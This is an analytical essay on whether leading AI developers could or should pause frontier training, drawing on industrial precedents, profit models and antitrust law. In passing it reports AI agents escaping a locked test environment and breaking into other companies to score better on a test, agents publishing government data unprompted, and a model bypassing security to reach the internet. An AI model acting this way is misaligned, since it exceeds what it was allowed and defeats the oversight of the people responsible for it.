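On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, though it gave up nothing by doing so. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. In its essay, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic supports a pause that the leading developers join together and can verify, but expects much less from one company stopping alone.

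In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped write the statement. That makes it less likely that the statement was a staff revolt and more likely that the companies wanted a rule that covered everyone.

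### OpenAI interrupts its training

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to slow down. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

In August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and this was a rare case of a developer's own safety threshold visibly affecting its work. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models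 for release. The largest run it had planned remained on hold, while smaller runs continued (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*).

By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra was so popular that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in order to save computing power. A company short of computing power may lose less by postponing a large training run, so OpenAI may have given up less in the August delay than it seemed to.

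Late in September OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, instead attributes the halt to an internal model that had bypassed security measures to reach the internet. Condon counts the September halt as the second in three months, which suggests that the July and August accounts describe the same earlier halt.

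OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to stop again. President Trump, who had just agreed with China's Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

All these halts followed an accident or an alarming test, so they resemble a manufacturer's recall more than a decision to give up a product. Still, OpenAI wrote in November that the September halt had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to the same standards, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). It did not say how large the disadvantage was.

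### Four leaders agree in nine hours

Between OpenAI's launch of Astra and its September halt, the industry's leaders agreed publicly that the industry should slow down. Altman had already told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

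He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and that the United States seek agreement with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. He also argued against American companies slowing down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead and endanger national security.

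*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He expected the shift towards safety to have a cost but thought keeping public confidence was worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the whole idea.

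That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required it. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal would be another attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning a rule that serves the companies it claims to restrain. His test was fair, because agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice, and a company that hopes to profit from a rule would agree as readily as a worried one.

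Anthropic immediately met a small part of the challenge by committing on its own to outside evaluators. In October it agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The next month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. That is the closest the federal government has come to adopting one company's practice, though advocating these steps does not oblige companies to take them.

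### Anthropic's November list

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, eleven weeks after the first. It proposes five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarises the principles and the steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

| Proposed legal duty | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
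| Submit to tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block release or internal training | Lets METR assess its models and practices |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Halt training or release when abilities outrun safety | Has delayed its next model and paused general releases |

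Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it straight away. Some reports from the first days of December mention a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that is Amodei's proposal for the law, and an official agency could lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to the difficulty of balancing safety against investors' pressure to keep pace. Neither wait delays the release of a model.

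The purpose of the wait is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with ever less human involvement. Researchers can keep working with the old model during the wait, so its effect depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make their work 25% faster, 14 days with it would produce as much work as 17.5 days with the old one, so a 14-day wait would put them 3.5 days behind. A wait of 60 to 90 days would put them 15 to 22.5 days behind.

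Häggström (2026) is scathing about the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond Anthropic's control, and calculates that six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Even that gain depends on all progress stopping during each wait. With the 25% figure, it would be 21 days.

The delay to the next model is a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. He calls six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He argues that American developers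 are rarely more than a few months apart, and that six weeks is almost half of a three-month gap.

Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more are following, including several of its most senior capability leads. This may be the most persuasive item on the list, since a company is reluctant to take such people off its main product. Staff who moved to security helped find and fix more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's systems.

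Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the essay, to $98.85. The company had sold shares to the public earlier that month at $83, and they had fallen below that price the week before. One day's movement can have many causes, but the rise gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to be expensive. They may have thought that a careful reputation would win customers, or that six weeks was too short to matter.

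About five hours after the essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They did not match the 14-day wait or the six-week delay. Altman had recently presented three pacing proposals to employees. He will probably find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree on one, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

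Amodei's position on federal law is some evidence that he does not want voluntary steps to substitute for rules. He wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with it. He could still have a commercial motive, because the law would hold every competitor at the frontier to the same limits as Anthropic.

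### Has any leading developer stopped?

| Act | What the company gave up | Did competitors copy it? | Did a rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Little; Anthropic and OpenAI later weakened their pledges | Yes, widely | Yes, in three states, without a pause |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About nine weeks of general sales | Partly; OpenAI slowed Astra over similar risks | No |
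| OpenAI's halts, July to September 2026 | Weeks of training | Not at the time | No |
| Anthropic's evaluators, from September 2026 | Some secrecy | No matching commitment yet | No; a White House accord recommends similar steps |
| Anthropic's delay and release pause, November 2026 | At least six weeks, and sales of new models | No | Too early to tell |

By early December 2026, no leading developer had unilaterally stopped training more capable models for more than a short time. OpenAI's September halt counts here as a unilateral pause because the company stopped work on its strongest models while competitors continued, but the halt was temporary. Amodei may extend Anthropic's delay in January. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, whose leaders endorsed the September essay, have announced no halt.

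The interruptions also did not visibly slow progress over the year. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measure of ability, called perplexity, on which lower is better. It was 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and had fallen by less than 0.10 by the end of 2025. In 2026 it fell to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased OpenAI model. 凤凰网 notes that it fell more in under a year than in the nearly four years before.

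Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is another conditional pledge, with no test or date.

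## How a frontier AI pause compares with the cases

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held up training for a few weeks, but no leading developer has tried a unilateral pause of many months. The cost of such a pause would depend on what the developer stops. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, a supporter explains to an opponent that a pause would slow only the training of new models, and that people could keep using existing ones. Anthropic's six-week delay works this way. It leaves the company's current models on sale, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

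Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes two ways for one developer to hold back. It can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lone pause of more than about three months would therefore probably mean dropping out. A pause required of all American developers could last two to four times as long before Chinese developers caught up.

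| Condition | A long pause by one developer | Closest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, measured harm | Mostly a forecast; one serious incident | DuPont, 1986 | Scientists could measure ozone |
| Substitute | Older models, already on sale | Tylenol caplets, 1986 | Caplets did not become outdated |
| Revenue given up | Little at first, perhaps most of it later | 3M for a short delay; none for a long halt | 3M had many other products |
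| Competitors filling the gap | They already sell similar models | Facial recognition, 2020 | A leading developer has a much larger share |
| Agency with authority | None over training | Dick's, 2018 | Some AI companies want a law; gun makers did not |
| Practice that can become a rule | Evaluators and waiting periods, more easily than a halt | StarKist, 1990 | Tuna boats already carried observers |
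| Checks abroad | No reliable method for training runs | 3M and Chinese PFOS | Chemists can detect PFOS |
| Time | Perhaps 6 to 12 months | Tylenol, 1982 | Suppliers already sold the seals |

### A danger that is mostly a forecast

In all five main cases, officials could point to something counted or measured, such as seven deaths or the level of PFOS in blood from blood banks. The best evidence of the danger that a frontier pause would address is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

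Sceptics doubt forecasts of AI disaster. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, "humans are still around" and unemployment is low. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a disaster by now, but weak evidence about models that nobody has built yet.

DuPont was in a similar position in September 1986, when Glas supported a limit on CFCs because scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth. Within two years the Ozone Trends Panel had measured the ozone losses, and DuPont's argument for waiting no longer held. AI developers can measure what their models can do. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks. But there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping control, so a developer that paused could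 wait a long time for comparable evidence.

### What customers would use instead

A paused developer could offer older models, systems built for one kind of work, or new models released more slowly with stronger safeguards. Older models are the easiest substitute to offer because customers already use them. Johnson & Johnson similarly already had caplets on the shelves when it gave up capsules in 1986.

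Caplets worked as well as the capsules they replaced, but a paused developer's model would fall further behind its competitors' every month. Felstead cites a METR finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued and the developer made no progress, its competitors' models would handle tasks about 27% longer than its own after six weeks, and eight times as long after a year. Narrower systems would help some customers but may not remove the danger, because a system that writes code well is also likely to be good at finding flaws in it.

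The share of revenue at stake grows in the same way. 3M gave up about 2% of its sales, CVS less than that and Dick's about 3%, and each had many other products to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their revenue from their models. They would lose very little in the first weeks of a pause, but could lose most of their customers after a year or two. Google could bear a pause more easily because it also has advertising revenue, so its pause would be less convincing evidence that it believed in the danger.

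### Competitors who already have the product

A frontier developer's competitors already sell models that do much the same work, so they are more like the specialist facial recognition suppliers in 2020 than the Chinese PFOS makers, who had to build up production first.

Limited computing power might slow competitors from taking a paused developer's place. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, emphasises how much the pace of AI depends on the supply of chips. A competitor that gained the paused developer's customers would need chips to serve them, and for a while it might have fewer left for training. This would help only if the paused developer used its own chips for safety research and existing models instead of letting competitors rent them.

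How much direct good one company's restraint does depends more on the kind of harm than on the company's market share. Each tonne of PFOS that nobody makes stays out of rivers, so 3M's exit did some good even while others continued. The worst AI risks may need only one developer to build a dangerous model. Carlsmith points out that if one developer drops out of the race, whoever stays in still poses the risk. A lone pause would therefore do little good directly, and most of its value would have to come from how competitors and governments responded.

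### Who could impose a rule, and what it would say

Felstead notes that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide that a model is too dangerous to build. The federal government has some power over finished models. In June 2026, according to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. But restricting who may use a model is far from having the power to stop training. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of an Axios report, reports that Amodei wants a law that would create such a power, among other things.

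A general halt would therefore probably need Congress, as Dick's main requests did. Congress is under more pressure this time. Berkowitz reported that in September members were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Lotz wrote in late November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were building. But President Trump opposed slowing down.

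Lawmakers would also need an existing practice to copy. California could write safety frameworks into law because several companies already had them. A pause is harder to define. Anthropic points out that a credible one has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Irving says one advantage of pausing alone is that a company can define the pause by its own teams and projects, then refine the definition with others later. That makes a pause easier to start, but a law covering the whole industry could not use a definition based on one company's teams and projects.

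Evaluators who work inside a company would be easier to require of everyone. Amodei committed Anthropic to them and asked governments to make other frontier companies do the same. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. The political scientist David Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. The tuna case supports both points. Observers on the boats made it possible to check StarKist's pledge, and the labelling law then made a false claim an offence.

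### Checking compliance abroad

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and planned to stop importing products that contained them, so a country that refused to join stood to lose customers. Customs officers could enforce this because a drum of CFCs is a physical object, and scientists could also detect the gases in the air. Members considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, and decided it was not feasible.

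Software written with a foreign AI model would resemble those circuit boards. A customs officer cannot tell from the finished code which model wrote it, or whether the model's developer broke a limit on training. Anthropic says that training is also far easier to hide than missile silos, that chips and data have many innocent uses, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. It adds that governments took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier arms treaties.

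Controlling the supply of advanced chips is the best available way to enforce a pause and persuade countries to join. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, and Goldstein thinks nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring that supply chain. Governments could sell chips to countries that accept inspections and refuse them to the rest, much as the Protocol's members did with CFCs. But the United States already limits chip exports to China, and Amodei wants to keep the limits, which leaves less to offer in return for joining. Goldstein doubts that China would join. China has called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

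The 3M case is a warning that the rest of the world can take a long time to follow. The treaty listing of PFOS took effect for China nearly fourteen years after 3M's announcement, even though laboratories could detect the chemical in blood and water.

### Less time than most of the precedents had

DuPont's phase-out came 27 months before the London amendments, and 3M's announcement came 22 months before the EPA's first final rule. In September 2026, Amodei warned about the next 6 to 12 months, so a rule on either schedule would come too late if he is right. Only the Tylenol and StarKist rules arrived faster, and in both cases companies could comply almost immediately.

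A pause also has to last long enough for useful safety work. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. Researchers can learn more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. One developer's lead over its American competitors is a few months, so it could not take an extra year by itself without falling behind.

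### The solvent example with a pause

In the solvent example, firm A earned 711 while nobody restrained itself and 900 under a rule that bound both firms. Suppose that A, instead of switching to the cleaner process, stops production altogether until a rule comes and earns nothing in the meantime. If *p* is again the probability of a rule, and there will be no rule unless A acts, stopping pays if

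900p + 0 × (1 − p) > 711

so *p* must be above 79%, compared with 47% when A only accepted a higher cost.

B also has more to lose from a rule after A stops. B then sells 40 units at a price of 60 and earns 1,600, which a rule would cut to 225, a loss of 1,375. If A had only switched to the cleaner process, the rule would cost B 578. B could therefore afford to spend more than twice as much fighting the rule if A stops.

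The 79% depends on several simplifications:

- **A earns nothing.** A paused developer would keep selling its existing models. If A kept half of its usual profit during the pause, the threshold would fall to 65%, and if it kept three-quarters, to 48%.
- **The rule favours A.** The 900 assumes that a rule raises B's costs much more than A's. A rule that halted every developer equally might simply return both firms to 711, and then no probability would make the pause profitable.
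- **There is no rule without A.** If a rule had a 20% chance anyway, A would need to raise it to 83%. If it had an 80% chance, A would need 96%.
- **Only profit counts.** A developer that believes its industry could cause a catastrophe has a reason to stop that does not appear in the calculation.

The calculation also assumes that the pause continues until a rule arrives. Irving proposes that the developer resume training if nobody follows. Suppose A stops for three months and then goes back to earning 711 a year if no rule has come. The pause costs 178. If a rule comes and lasts three years, A gains 189 a year, or 567 in total, so the pause breaks even at a 31% chance of producing a rule. A full year's pause would cost 711, more than the 567 A would gain from the rule.

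This assumes A can return to its old position. A solvent maker probably can, because its customers need the same solvent as before. An AI developer would come back with an older model and perhaps without some of its staff.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

American antitrust law targets agreements between competitors, so a company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk. Felstead concludes that the risk is also low if several developers pause, as long as each decides for itself under public pressure.

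He contrasts this with a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, the other developers would be notified and pause work on similar models, and everyone would resume after meeting set safety thresholds. If the developers signed such an agreement with each other, a court might condemn it outright. They would be legally safer if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

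For a joint pause to be effective, the developers would need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, verification and penalties for cheating. A plaintiff in an antitrust suit could use each of these to prove an agreement, and a company that lost would owe three times the damages. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials promised not to.

A new law would remove most of the problem, but its form would matter. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but he wants a narrow one with conditions that keep companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

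The tuna canners announced their pledges separately, which avoids most of the antitrust risk. Leading AI developers could do the same if they really did decide separately. Irving's conditional pause might be a little riskier than a plain one, because a developer that promises to resume unless others stop is publicly inviting them to limit output together.

### The case for stopping alone

Few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, and Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, calls this the critical barrier to oversight. More essays will not change this distrust. Giving up months of progress while competitors continued would be very hard for a company using safety talk as advertising to justify to its investors.

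By Spence's logic, the pause would persuade officials most if it came from a developer with the most to lose. A company that had fallen behind or was short of computing power would lose less by stopping, so officials would learn less from its decision. They would also need proof that a company had stopped, which evaluators inside it could provide.

Irving proposes a limited pause to answer the usual objections. During it, the developer would stop training frontier models, perhaps halt smaller-scale capabilities research too, and move those staff to alignment (making models behave as intended) and to products. He also disputes that promising to pause if others do would be an easier first step, because a company would have to decide whether ambiguous signs from its competitors met the condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

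Competitors might follow because they are afraid too. Carlsmith illustrates this with two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your side builds it first, 60% if the other side does, and 10% if neither rushes.

Suppose you value a world that survives at 100 if your side leads it, 60 if the other side leads it, and 80 if the two sides share it. If the other side waits, rushing is worth 50 to you and waiting is worth 72, so you wait. If the other side rushes, waiting is worth only 24, so you rush too. Each side does what it expects the other to do, and a credible pause by one side could change what the other expects.

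The result depends on the value you assign to each outcome. If you think a world led by the other side is worth 0 and a shared one 50, waiting is worth 45 and you rush no matter what the other side does. A competitor that does not believe in the danger will also carry on, as Carlsmith accepts.

Competitors have sometimes followed quickly. StarKist's did so within hours, and in September 2026 the leaders of three rival AI developers endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours, though only in words. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that this agreement came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the technology. One person's resignation may have done more to start the discussion than years of company statements, although the July break-ins had already alarmed people.

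### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic objects that a lone pause only changes who leads, and it warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing this, but the argument would apply equally to a company without that interest. AI customers can also change suppliers easily, which supports the argument.

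3M's experience also partly supports it. The EPA quickly made a rule on PFOS, but for PFOA, which 3M's competitors kept making, it had to rely on companies to act voluntarily. PFOA is the better comparison, because if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would still be training models and could lobby against a rule.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different argument in a post against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it. Alexander wants a global pause but thinks the world probably won't get one. Without one, he argues, people's safety will depend on whether the companies at the frontier care about alignment. If the most careful companies stop and their most careful employees resign, the world will be worse prepared for a future without a global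 pause.

Mowshowitz accepts that the world should prepare for both outcomes, but he doubts that moderate versions of stopping would do the damage Alexander describes. Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, because a developer that resumes when nobody follows has not left the frontier to others. Alexander's objection applies much more strongly to a permanent exit than to a three-month pause.

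A pause by one company might also fail to persuade the industry's critics. AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, who had dared the developers to slow down by themselves, still called Amodei's plan regulatory capture after Anthropic delayed its next model. He may have thought the six-week delay was too short, but some critics may doubt the sincerity of any sacrifice that comes with a request for regulation.

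### Smaller steps that fit the precedents better

The companies in the earlier cases withdrew one product, changed a package or stopped buying from certain suppliers, and none gave up its main business. A regulator or legislature could describe what they had done in a few sentences. Several partial forms of restraint in AI are closer to these steps than a full halt would be.

A pause on release is the kind of pause closest to the Tylenol case. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this so its safeguards could keep up with development. Medicine makers had to seal their bottles before they could ship more, and a law could similarly forbid general release until a model had specified safeguards. Such a law would not address dangers that arise inside the company during training, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped.

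A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one addresses those dangers. Lawmakers can also copy it, lengthen it or shorten it. Evaluators inside the company could check that it waited, as observers on tuna boats checked the nets. A training delay with a fixed review date, like Anthropic's delay to January, would cost more and give competitors a definite period in which to respond.

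These steps cost little compared with a long pause, so they are weaker signals, and they could also preempt regulation. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If every leading developer adopted a 14-day wait, legislators might see less need for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, as the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues would suggest.
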